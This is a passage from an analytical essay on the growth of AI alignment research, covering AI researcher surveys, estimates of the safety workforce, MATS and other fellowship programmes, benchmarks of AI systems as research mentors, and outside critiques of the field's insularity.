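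Money better explains who could start work on alignment than who wanted to. The number of applications in 2015 suggests that far more academics were interested than the Future of Life Institute could fund, although some may have mostly wanted the grants. Those grants ended before interest surged in 2020, so they can't have caused the surge directly, but they may have contributed through the students they supported. Companies also started paying well for people who could make language models behave as intended, and it's hard to separate the effect of the pay from that of the work's practical usefulness. Money is a poor explanation for the beliefs of Bengio and Hinton, who could easily get funding for other research. Hinton gave up a job at Google, although he was ready to leave partly because he was 75.

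Practical usefulness is the explanation that best fits the growth of alignment research. It explains when the growth happened, why researchers preferred methods that improved existing models, and why many of them worked on alignment while rejecting the idea of existential risk. It doesn't explain the fear, because a method that makes a chatbot more helpful is more likely to reassure most of its users than to frighten them.

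The best explanation for that is alarm at what the models could do, which is the reason Bengio and Hinton themselves gave. It also explains why Carlini was unmoved by GPT-2. But people react differently to the same capabilities. In 2012, Hinton's online course on neural networks convinced Krueger that human-level AI was perhaps a couple of decades away. Three years later, Hinton himself still expected it no sooner than 2070. LeCun, who had shared a prize with Bengio and Hinton and known them for decades, saw the same language models as they did in 2022 and 2023 and wasn't alarmed. People's views about what intelligence required must have affected what they concluded from the models.

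Hinton's resignation in 2023 can't have started a trend that began in 2020, and the public programmes of 2023 and 2025 can't have produced the researchers who were already in the field. Dates can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement, because they all came within about six months and each made the others more newsworthy.

Public documents also show when people announced a change of mind, but not when it happened. If researchers kept quiet because they feared for their careers, as Krueger says, some of the sudden shift in 2023 was people voicing concerns they already had. The documents also over-represent famous people, whose reasons may not be typical. A survey might have reached a professor who quietly took on an alignment student in 2021 but signed no open letter.

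## Surveys of what AI researchers think of alignment

Few AI researchers have explained their views on alignment in public, so surveys are the best check on whether the rest of the profession changed its views along with Bengio and Hinton. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In an October 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so these figures are only a rough sign that opinion has moved.

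A University College London team found less alarm among AI researchers when it surveyed more than 4,000 of them in summer 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Their most common concerns were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, wrote that the results suggest they are not.

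This can be consistent with the longest-running series of surveys, by AI Impacts, in which the typical researcher gives a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A person can believe both that AI will probably do more good than harm and that it has a small chance of ending in disaster. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Someone with these views could easily name misinformation as a bigger worry, because it is already happening.

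### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Only AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions about alignment over several years. The group and its collaborators send the surveys to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 results. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that the 2024 results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

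For the questions on alignment, respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, who warns that with highly advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then rate how important this problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today. In a separate question, they say whether society should give AI safety research in general more or less priority than it does now.

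| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | May–June | June–August | October |
| Who received invitations | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | A random half of the authors at the same two | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Alignment is a very important problem, or among the most important in the field | 39% | Over half | 54% |
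| Alignment is among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Alignment is much harder than other problems in AI | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

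To keep the surveys short, the researchers put most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2016, 167 people answered the question about priority, compared with 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. At these sample sizes, the 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 has a margin of about six points, so it may be due to chance.

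Researchers were much less willing to say that alignment deserved people's time. In 2016, 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it more valuable. The share who thought it more valuable rose to 27% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), but in 2023 most respondents still didn't think so. Many researchers evidently consider alignment important and difficult but would leave it to someone else or to a later date.

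### Before or after ChatGPT

Nearly all of the rise in concern about alignment came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since AI Impacts had closed that year's survey on 3 August. Krueger likewise recalls professors asking him about the risk in 2021 and 2022, well before Bengio and Hinton spoke out. This timing makes it unlikely that the profession simply followed its most famous members.

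The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues might help to date the change more closely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, mostly in September and October 2019, and that 524 took part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have priority. Much of the shift may therefore have come before GPT-3, and so before alignment methods had improved any major commercial product. But AI Impacts cautions that Zhang's team reworded many of the 2016 questions. On the reworded long-run question, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, so treating the 2019 survey as part of the same series would suggest that fear had fallen and then recovered.

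After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers' forecasts changed more than their level of concern. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Bengio had shortened his own forecast for similar reasons and become much more worried, but his colleagues on average had not. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the share who ranked alignment among the field's most important problems fell from 20% to 13%.

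The questions may partly explain this. Respondents estimated the long-run effects of very advanced AI, assuming that somebody eventually builds it. An earlier arrival date needn't change that estimate, although it should greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 years. The question on priority was about whether society should do more than it does now. Companies and governments were doing more about safety in late 2023 than in mid-2022, so a researcher who gave the same answer both times may have wanted a higher level of effort the second time.

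Language researchers knew the new systems best, and many of them were already worried before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population replied, or about 5%. The statement also covers more than misalignment, since a military system that obeyed its instructions perfectly could cause such a catastrophe.

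### Whether senior researchers moved

A rise in concern could mean that senior researchers changed their minds or that younger people with different views joined them. The field grew so fast that newcomers could account for the whole change. Grace's team contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. In 2022, a 17% response rate implies about 4,300 invitations. These went to half the authors at the two conferences, so the total was roughly 8,700. Even if everyone contacted in 2016 was still publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of that total.

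The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research could have risen from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a fifth of the 2022 respondents were already in the field in 2016, and 49% of them still wanted more priority for safety research. The overall figure would reach 68% if about 73% of the newcomers wanted it too, which is quite possible.

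By 2023, at least, senior researchers were not much less worried than everyone else. Grace and colleagues broke down the answers of people who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 5 years in their current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years | 51% |
| At least 20 years | 48% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
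| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |

The most experienced researchers were somewhat less worried, but the most cited were about as worried as the rest. The median answer to this question has stayed at 5% since 2016, so the breakdown can't show which researchers accounted for the changes on other questions. There is no comparable breakdown for the importance of alignment or the priority of safety research.

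There is little other evidence about what senior people think. A 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors found that 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. This optimism doesn't rule out concern about extinction, since optimists in AI Impacts' survey often took that risk seriously too. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited people in AI as a separate group for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Asking the same people the same questions again would test more directly whether senior opinion has changed.

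### Who replies

Müller and Bostrom told the 100 researchers that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered, and urged them to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacts for its surveys don't answer, which skews the results if those who do are unusually worried or unworried about AI.

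Senior researchers are less likely to reply to surveys. In 2016, respondents had an average of 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of people who hadn't replied. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as authors overall. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers. She suggested to Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys attract more junior people with less email to answer, along with people who want to make their views known. She also objected that the researchers had left out the leading AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have put other harms first.

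As precautions, Grace's team described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 to people who replied. There is also some evidence from 2022, when Grace tried different combinations of logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, hoping to get more replies. The combinations drew similar response rates of 8–9% before reminders. The trial was informal, but Grace thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logos had attracted many more people.

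A better reason to trust the 5% figure is that it doesn't depend on enthusiasts. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the same as the whole sample. They are unlikely to have replied out of a strong interest in the subject. This evidence comes from the person who runs the survey, but anyone can check it using the anonymised data the team has published.

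Grace considers her survey stronger than UCL's, which had a 4% response rate and, she says, chose whom to contact less transparently. She is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the lower response rate does increase the risk that UCL's respondents differ from researchers as a whole.

A bias distorts comparisons over time only if it grows or shrinks between surveys. The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is the safest, because the team sampled authors from the same two conferences and kept nearly all the questions the same. In 2023 the team added authors from four more venues. If these authors had been less worried about AI, including them could have hidden a rise in concern after ChatGPT, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

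### How the wording changes the answers

Small changes to a survey question can shift researchers' forecasts more than years of AI progress do. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. In an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) could not explain the gap.

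The answers on extinction have a similar problem. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 10% for the second outcome and 5% for the first. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. So the 5% is better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk than of how large they think it is.

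In the alignment questions, respondents also read Russell's side of the argument just before giving their opinion. If they had read LeCun's reply as well, fewer might have called the problem very important. The 54% figure is therefore a doubtful estimate of how many researchers would bring up alignment themselves. The wording doesn't cast doubt on the rise since 2016, because respondents read the same argument each time.

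The broad definition of safety research includes making AI systems easier to interpret, mathematically verifying software, and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI, as well as existential risk. In 2023 half the respondents also saw research on biased AI listed as an example, which made no significant difference to their answers. Someone who wants much more of this work may still have no interest in alignment, so a funder couldn't use the 70% figure to estimate how many professors would supervise an alignment student.

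### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers who have thought more about advanced AI are more worried about it. In a 2023 survey, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about its social impacts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little or very little. This may be because thinking about the subject makes people worried, or because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

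Interviews can help separate these explanations. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about the main arguments for risk from advanced AI. The researchers disagreed about whether the arguments were sound. A common objection was that people would solve alignment problems in the normal course of developing AI. When Gates followed up some months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though far fewer had done anything differently at work. This suggests that arguments can change some researchers' beliefs even without an alarming new model. But there was no comparison group, and people may overstate to a friendly interviewer how much a conversation affected them.

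Years later, many experts still hadn't heard of basic ideas in alignment. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the worry about subgoals that Hinton had been raising publicly since 2023. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some might become more concerned if they learned more, while others may not have read about the subject because they saw little merit in it.

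## How alignment trains its own experts: headcounts and programme results

The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 people in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

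The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 68 active organisations. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, close to the 24% in the first row of the mentor-growth table. But the method understates growth because it gives each organisation the same number of staff in every year since its founding. A group with ten people now is counted as having ten in 2015, even if it began with two. The separate estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year.

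University researchers are probably the largest group missing from the list. A reader who works on technical safety in academia objected that the list really counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and the author agreed. Only about 130 of the technical workers on the list are in university groups. In an earlier comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author suspected that safety work was growing faster in academia than at new nonprofits.

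Company staff are also hard to count from outside. The list gives 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, complained that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but that could still mean a few hundred people, more than the list gives. Other errors make the list's total too high. Apart Research appears twice, and an employee of a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

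Figures from 2026 suggest that the field is now much larger than the 1,100 people counted in 2025, or that people define it more loosely. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 people who took part in one organisation's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs, which is almost as many as the entire 2025 count. It also cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. The number of people who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but anyone with a profile can add the label, so the rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

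### How a fellowship replaces a supervisor

A research fellowship divides a PhD supervisor's work among several people and fits it into months instead of years. Stanford students started MATS, the largest such fellowship in AI safety, as a part-time project in 2021. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) how Ryan Kidd became co-director of MATS. Kidd took part in the pilot with John Wentworth as his mentor and sent the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. They invited him to join them, and he has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

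Selection begins with a form that takes an hour or two. In a review of its admissions, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened them and scored those who passed. For experimental research, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant field who scored 8 out of 10 for research skills therefore lost 1.6 points overall, more than perfect soft skills could add. Max Delbrück would probably have lost marks this way when he moved from physics to biology. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Kidd, adds that in practice applicants need some tangible research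 output. MATS therefore depends on others to give newcomers their first research experience.

About 600 applicants went on to choose particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. A cohort has around 100 mentors, and most can take only one or two fellows.

The research period lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows work on a project with their mentor, and a research manager helps them define it, make progress and deal with obstacles. This should leave the mentor more time for judgements that require an expert, such as whether the question is worth asking. According to MATS, fellows get housing, $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing. At the end they present their work at a symposium, where people other than their mentor can judge it.

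Over 80% of fellows then get an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a fellow can spend more than a year in the programme. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered $7,680 a month during the extension, plus $8,000 a month for computing. MATS is also starting a residency for up to 30 people a year, and the first residents are due to begin in early 2027.

| | Latest figure for MATS |
|---|---|
| Applicants, summer 2026 | About 2,200 |
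| Offers, summer 2026 | About 120 |
| Mentors in a cohort | About 100 |
| Fellows since late 2021 | Over 527 |
| Papers by fellows | Over 200 |
| Fellows from before 2025 now working on AI safety | About 80% |
| Fellows from before 2025 who founded an AI safety organisation or team | About 10% |
| Former fellows who now mentor | No published total |

The missing figure in the last row would be the best measure of whether alignment can train its own experts. Some alumni have gone on to mentor others. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic and has mentored several groups of newcomers, some of them at MATS. The share of alumni who founded organisations or teams is a rough substitute for the missing figure, since many founders supervise researchers. But some founders don't, and other alumni supervise people without having founded either.

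MATS also vouches for its fellows. Of the 123 alumni who answered its 2025 survey, 32 mentioned research or technical skills when asked how the programme had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS puts connections and credentials ahead of skills in its written summary. Its table lists skills first, but the three answers about reputation and contacts together received more than twice as many mentions.

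### A shorter course and a part-time scheme

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses in AI safety with a staff of seven. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them, or about 14%, now have full-time safety jobs. MATS's 80% is much higher, but MATS chooses people who have already done research, while many of BlueDot's students are new to the subject. An introductory course can teach thousands of people what the problems are without taking much of any expert's time, but it can't give each of them months of supervised research. It therefore probably adds more people who need mentors than people who can mentor.

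SPAR, run by the nonprofit Kairos, is a part-time research programme that connects newcomers with mentors remotely. Participants can try research without giving up a job or a degree, and they can show the work when they apply to MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 people from nine fellowships, found that 13 had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other programme. Doing both programmes partly solves the problem of getting a first research experience, but it takes two mentors' time for one newcomer.

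### What the results can't show

The 80% figure for MATS has some outside support, since *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found about the same share across all nine fellowships. Its author called the result directional because he used AI tools to collect information from people's profiles and had no formal definition of who counted as working in AI safety. He also estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

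MATS's alumni survey is less reliable because alumni who are doing well are more likely to reply, and MATS itself treats the answers as an upper bound. Its table also lists 94% of respondents in one recent cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or the table contains a mistake.

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure what MATS achieved, because MATS offers places to about one applicant in 18 and prefers those who have already done relevant research. Many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Kidd partly accepts this. In reply to an outside evaluation, Kidd explained that MATS emphasises accelerating researchers more than converting people to the cause, because training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship. If so, the number still in the field matters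 less than how much sooner MATS made them useful and how much it improved their research.

In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, what had influenced them. 60% named a programme or organisation that its team funded among their four most important influences. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, but only six people named MATS, which was still new. Respondents knew that a major funder was asking, and the survey left out people who took a course and lost interest. 80,000 Hours uses the survey as evidence that field-building works, although it benefits from that conclusion.

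Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of what fellows learn. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, and 41% could get a job offer from a safety team. The mentors were making predictions about fellows they had chosen themselves. MATS later found that a single impression of overall quality accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

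Applications are a poor guide to these ratings. In three cohorts, what MATS knew about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. The test may still be useful, because MATS never sees how the people it rejected would have done, and those who got in despite low scores probably had other strengths. But these results suggest that luck plays a large part in who gets a place.

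### A fairer test

Luck in selection would make it easier to evaluate MATS fairly. If MATS can't reliably tell which of two borderline applicants is better, the one it accepts is much like the one it rejects, and any later difference between them is probably due to the programme. MATS could compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones each mentor turned down. It would need to choose the outcomes beforehand, such as how soon people found research jobs, how reviewers rated their papers without knowing who had been a fellow, and whether they were supervising others five years later.

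The comparison has to be between applicants just above and just below each mentor's own cutoff, even though that means combining many small groups. The earlier cut, to about 600 applicants, would be simpler to use because it depended on a single score. But mentors hardly ever ranked applicants who scored near the bottom of the 600, so those who just made that cut were almost as unlikely to get a place as those who just missed it.

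One cohort wouldn't be enough. Suppose that 80% of borderline fellows and 65% of near misses are working in alignment two years later. With 60 people in each group, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. With 180 in each group, the margin would fall to about nine points. MATS now plans three cohorts a year, so it could include enough people in a year or two and then wait for the results.

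People who just miss a place often apply again or join another fellowship, so the test would compare MATS with the next best option rather than with no training. That would still help a funder choose between programmes, but a small difference wouldn't mean that mentoring has no value. A lottery among borderline applicants would be a cleaner test, and MATS could run one without admitting anyone it considered unsuitable.

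### What is scarce now

Richard Ngo thought in 2023 that the field was mainly short of mentors, and Kidd has also described them as scarce. The shortage seems to have eased, at least at MATS, which had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and now has about 100 for a cohort of 120. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72% of alumni considered mentorship a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part. But adding mentors doesn't necessarily add good supervision. MATS found that the mentors who contributed the least generally had very little time or less experience of mentoring.

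Others think managers and founders are now harder to find. 80,000 Hours blames a lack of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs, and says experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful doing something else. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, expect fellowships to train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 but only around 300 people for non-research work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. MATS now describes the bottleneck as "increasingly organizational" and has added a track for founders and people who run programmes.

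Bergal even thinks that many of the people Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would do more good by starting or helping to run training programmes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, her colleagues expect each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that might otherwise go unspent because nobody has time to assess the proposals. The same funder needed a large panel to assess MIRI in 2016 and still wasn't sure of its verdict, so people who can judge proposals plausibly remain scarce.

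These claims come mostly from people who are recruiting for the roles they describe as hard to fill. Bergal funds training programmes, Kidd runs one, and the post about grantmakers is a job advertisement. The claims may still be right, since organisations advertise for people they can't find. Figures on how long each kind of vacancy stays open would be more convincing than the anecdotes organisations usually offer.

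A field can easily have too many beginners and too few people able to manage them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that more than 10% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards, perhaps because they wanted more training or perhaps because they couldn't find a post. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but 80,000 Hours says that only a small fraction have what employers want and that these people tend to get several offers. Training more researchers immediately adds to the number of beginners, and it eases the shortage of managers only if enough of the new researchers stay and learn to supervise.

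### AI systems as substitute mentors

AI systems might ease the shortage if they could give newcomers some of the advice that mentors give. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. Models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. They described each experiment to the same AI coding agent, which did all the coding, ran the experiment and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip.

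Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert on a problem needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores were improving more slowly.

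A mentor who meets a fellow once a week spends much of that time on what to try next and what the last result means. Models can already help with both questions at any hour, but they were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so a beginner who copied it could mistake random variation for a real improvement.

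The problems in TasteVal also came with a clear score, which most alignment research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They found no ideas that were new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, and the human experts didn't produce any either. More importantly for a young field, TasteVal supplied the research problems, so it didn't test the ability to choose one, which newcomers to alignment have found hardest to learn.

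*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that skill. Baig and colleagues asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tried, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Most models did little better than chance, including some that excel at other kinds of work. Newer models may do better, but one co-author thought it unclear whether training a model to do well on one test of this kind would improve its judgement elsewhere.

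The researchers often disagreed with each other too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after they had talked through their differences and Baig and colleagues had kept only the confident judgements. The 92 pairs were easier still to judge, because the researchers' scores for the two proposals had to differ by at least two points out of five. With this much disagreement, two mentors could easily give a newcomer opposite advice about the same project, and a model trained on their opinions would reproduce their disagreement. At present, AI can mostly replace the supervision that any good machine-learning researcher could provide, but it is much less able to tell a newcomer which alignment problems matter.

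AI could also take away the work that juniors learn from. In TasteVal, an AI agent did all the programming, which is a large part of what a new research engineer would normally do. A MATS fellow's weekly stipend would pay for about four attempts by Opus 5.5. An organisation that wants only the results has a reason to use the model, but using it doesn't train the human mentors the field will need if people are to keep directing the research. No programme has yet published figures showing that alignment organisations are hiring fewer juniors because of AI.

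Alignment organisations are preparing for more automation while continuing to train people. Baig and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, say that automating safety research might become necessary if AI speeds up other AI research so much that people can't keep up with the risks. 80,000 Hours expects the social and entrepreneurial skills of people who run programmes to become more valuable as AI advances. MATS is adding cohorts and residencies, which suggests it expects junior researchers to remain useful for some time, though it would also be reluctant to conclude that its own programme was unnecessary.

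In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 said they would already be putting less effort into beginners. Another replied that people don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially when models can fill gaps in their knowledge. Both could be right about different jobs. AI might help a beginner contribute within months, but it is much less likely to make them a mentor by 2028.

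## Outside observers on a field built apart from universities

Alignment researchers have built fellowships such as MATS outside universities. They also have their own funders, places to publish, and ways of deciding whom to trust. Sociologists, journalists and academics in neighbouring fields have examined these arrangements, mostly by interviewing people and reading what the community publishes.

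### Substitutes for journals, degrees and grants

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, where a good post quickly attracts detailed comments. Transformer investigated the field's insularity and reported that people who want to join the Alignment Forum have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators don't consider a job in alignment sufficient. Journals, by contrast, accept submissions from strangers, although their reviewers may favour names they know.

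Reputation also largely substitutes for credentials in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Universities also have to vet strangers, and use degrees and publications to make this easier.

Most money for nonprofits comes from donors worried about advanced AI, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Between January 2024 and the time of Transformer's investigation, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to organisations, universities and individuals working in this area, about ten times what either the American or the British public programme started with.

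The main reason for doing without journals is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is far too long in AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect a sudden leap to AGI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

### How conviction and research support each other

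Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied this connection in a 2024 article for the journal First Monday. The article draws on the community's own institutions and writings, and describes the people involved as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team's research started in 2022 with the Future Fund, a charity backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the career site 80,000 Hours. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, mentions a second project by the team, on alignment researchers' daily work.

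The First Monday article examines four parts of the community:

- Forums and career advice bring people in. 80,000 Hours, for instance, recommends problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and lists jobs for people who want to work on them.
- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give people a reason to hurry.
- Research papers, many of them posted online without peer review, give other members something to build on straight away.
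- Prize competitions let a funder choose a question and reward the answers its judges like best.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that members' moral convictions and their claims to knowledge have become hard to separate. A student who wants to prevent a catastrophe might join a reading group, follow the forums and take a job the community recommends. The student may then produce forecasts or papers that convince the next student the danger is real. Members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who hears the same warning from all three might not realise that the people giving it learned it from the same community.

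This is a plausible account of how a belief spreads, but it would fit a true belief as well as a false one. For example, people who study climate change also care about the outcome and recruit students who share their concern. The team deliberately left other communities, such as AI ethics, out of its analysis, so it can't show that this community reinforces its own beliefs more than others do.

Ahmed is also a critic of the community. On Overthink, she called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and complained that nobody makes the field's leaders discuss what would be lost if they were wrong. But she found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest" and did not want to dismiss everything they were working on.

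### Too few independent judges

Alignment researchers often write for people who already agree with them about what matters. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. A writing course could fix the second problem, but the first is more worrying because these researchers didn't think they needed other readers.

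Companies review their researchers' work, but not necessarily for quality. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher at the company said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

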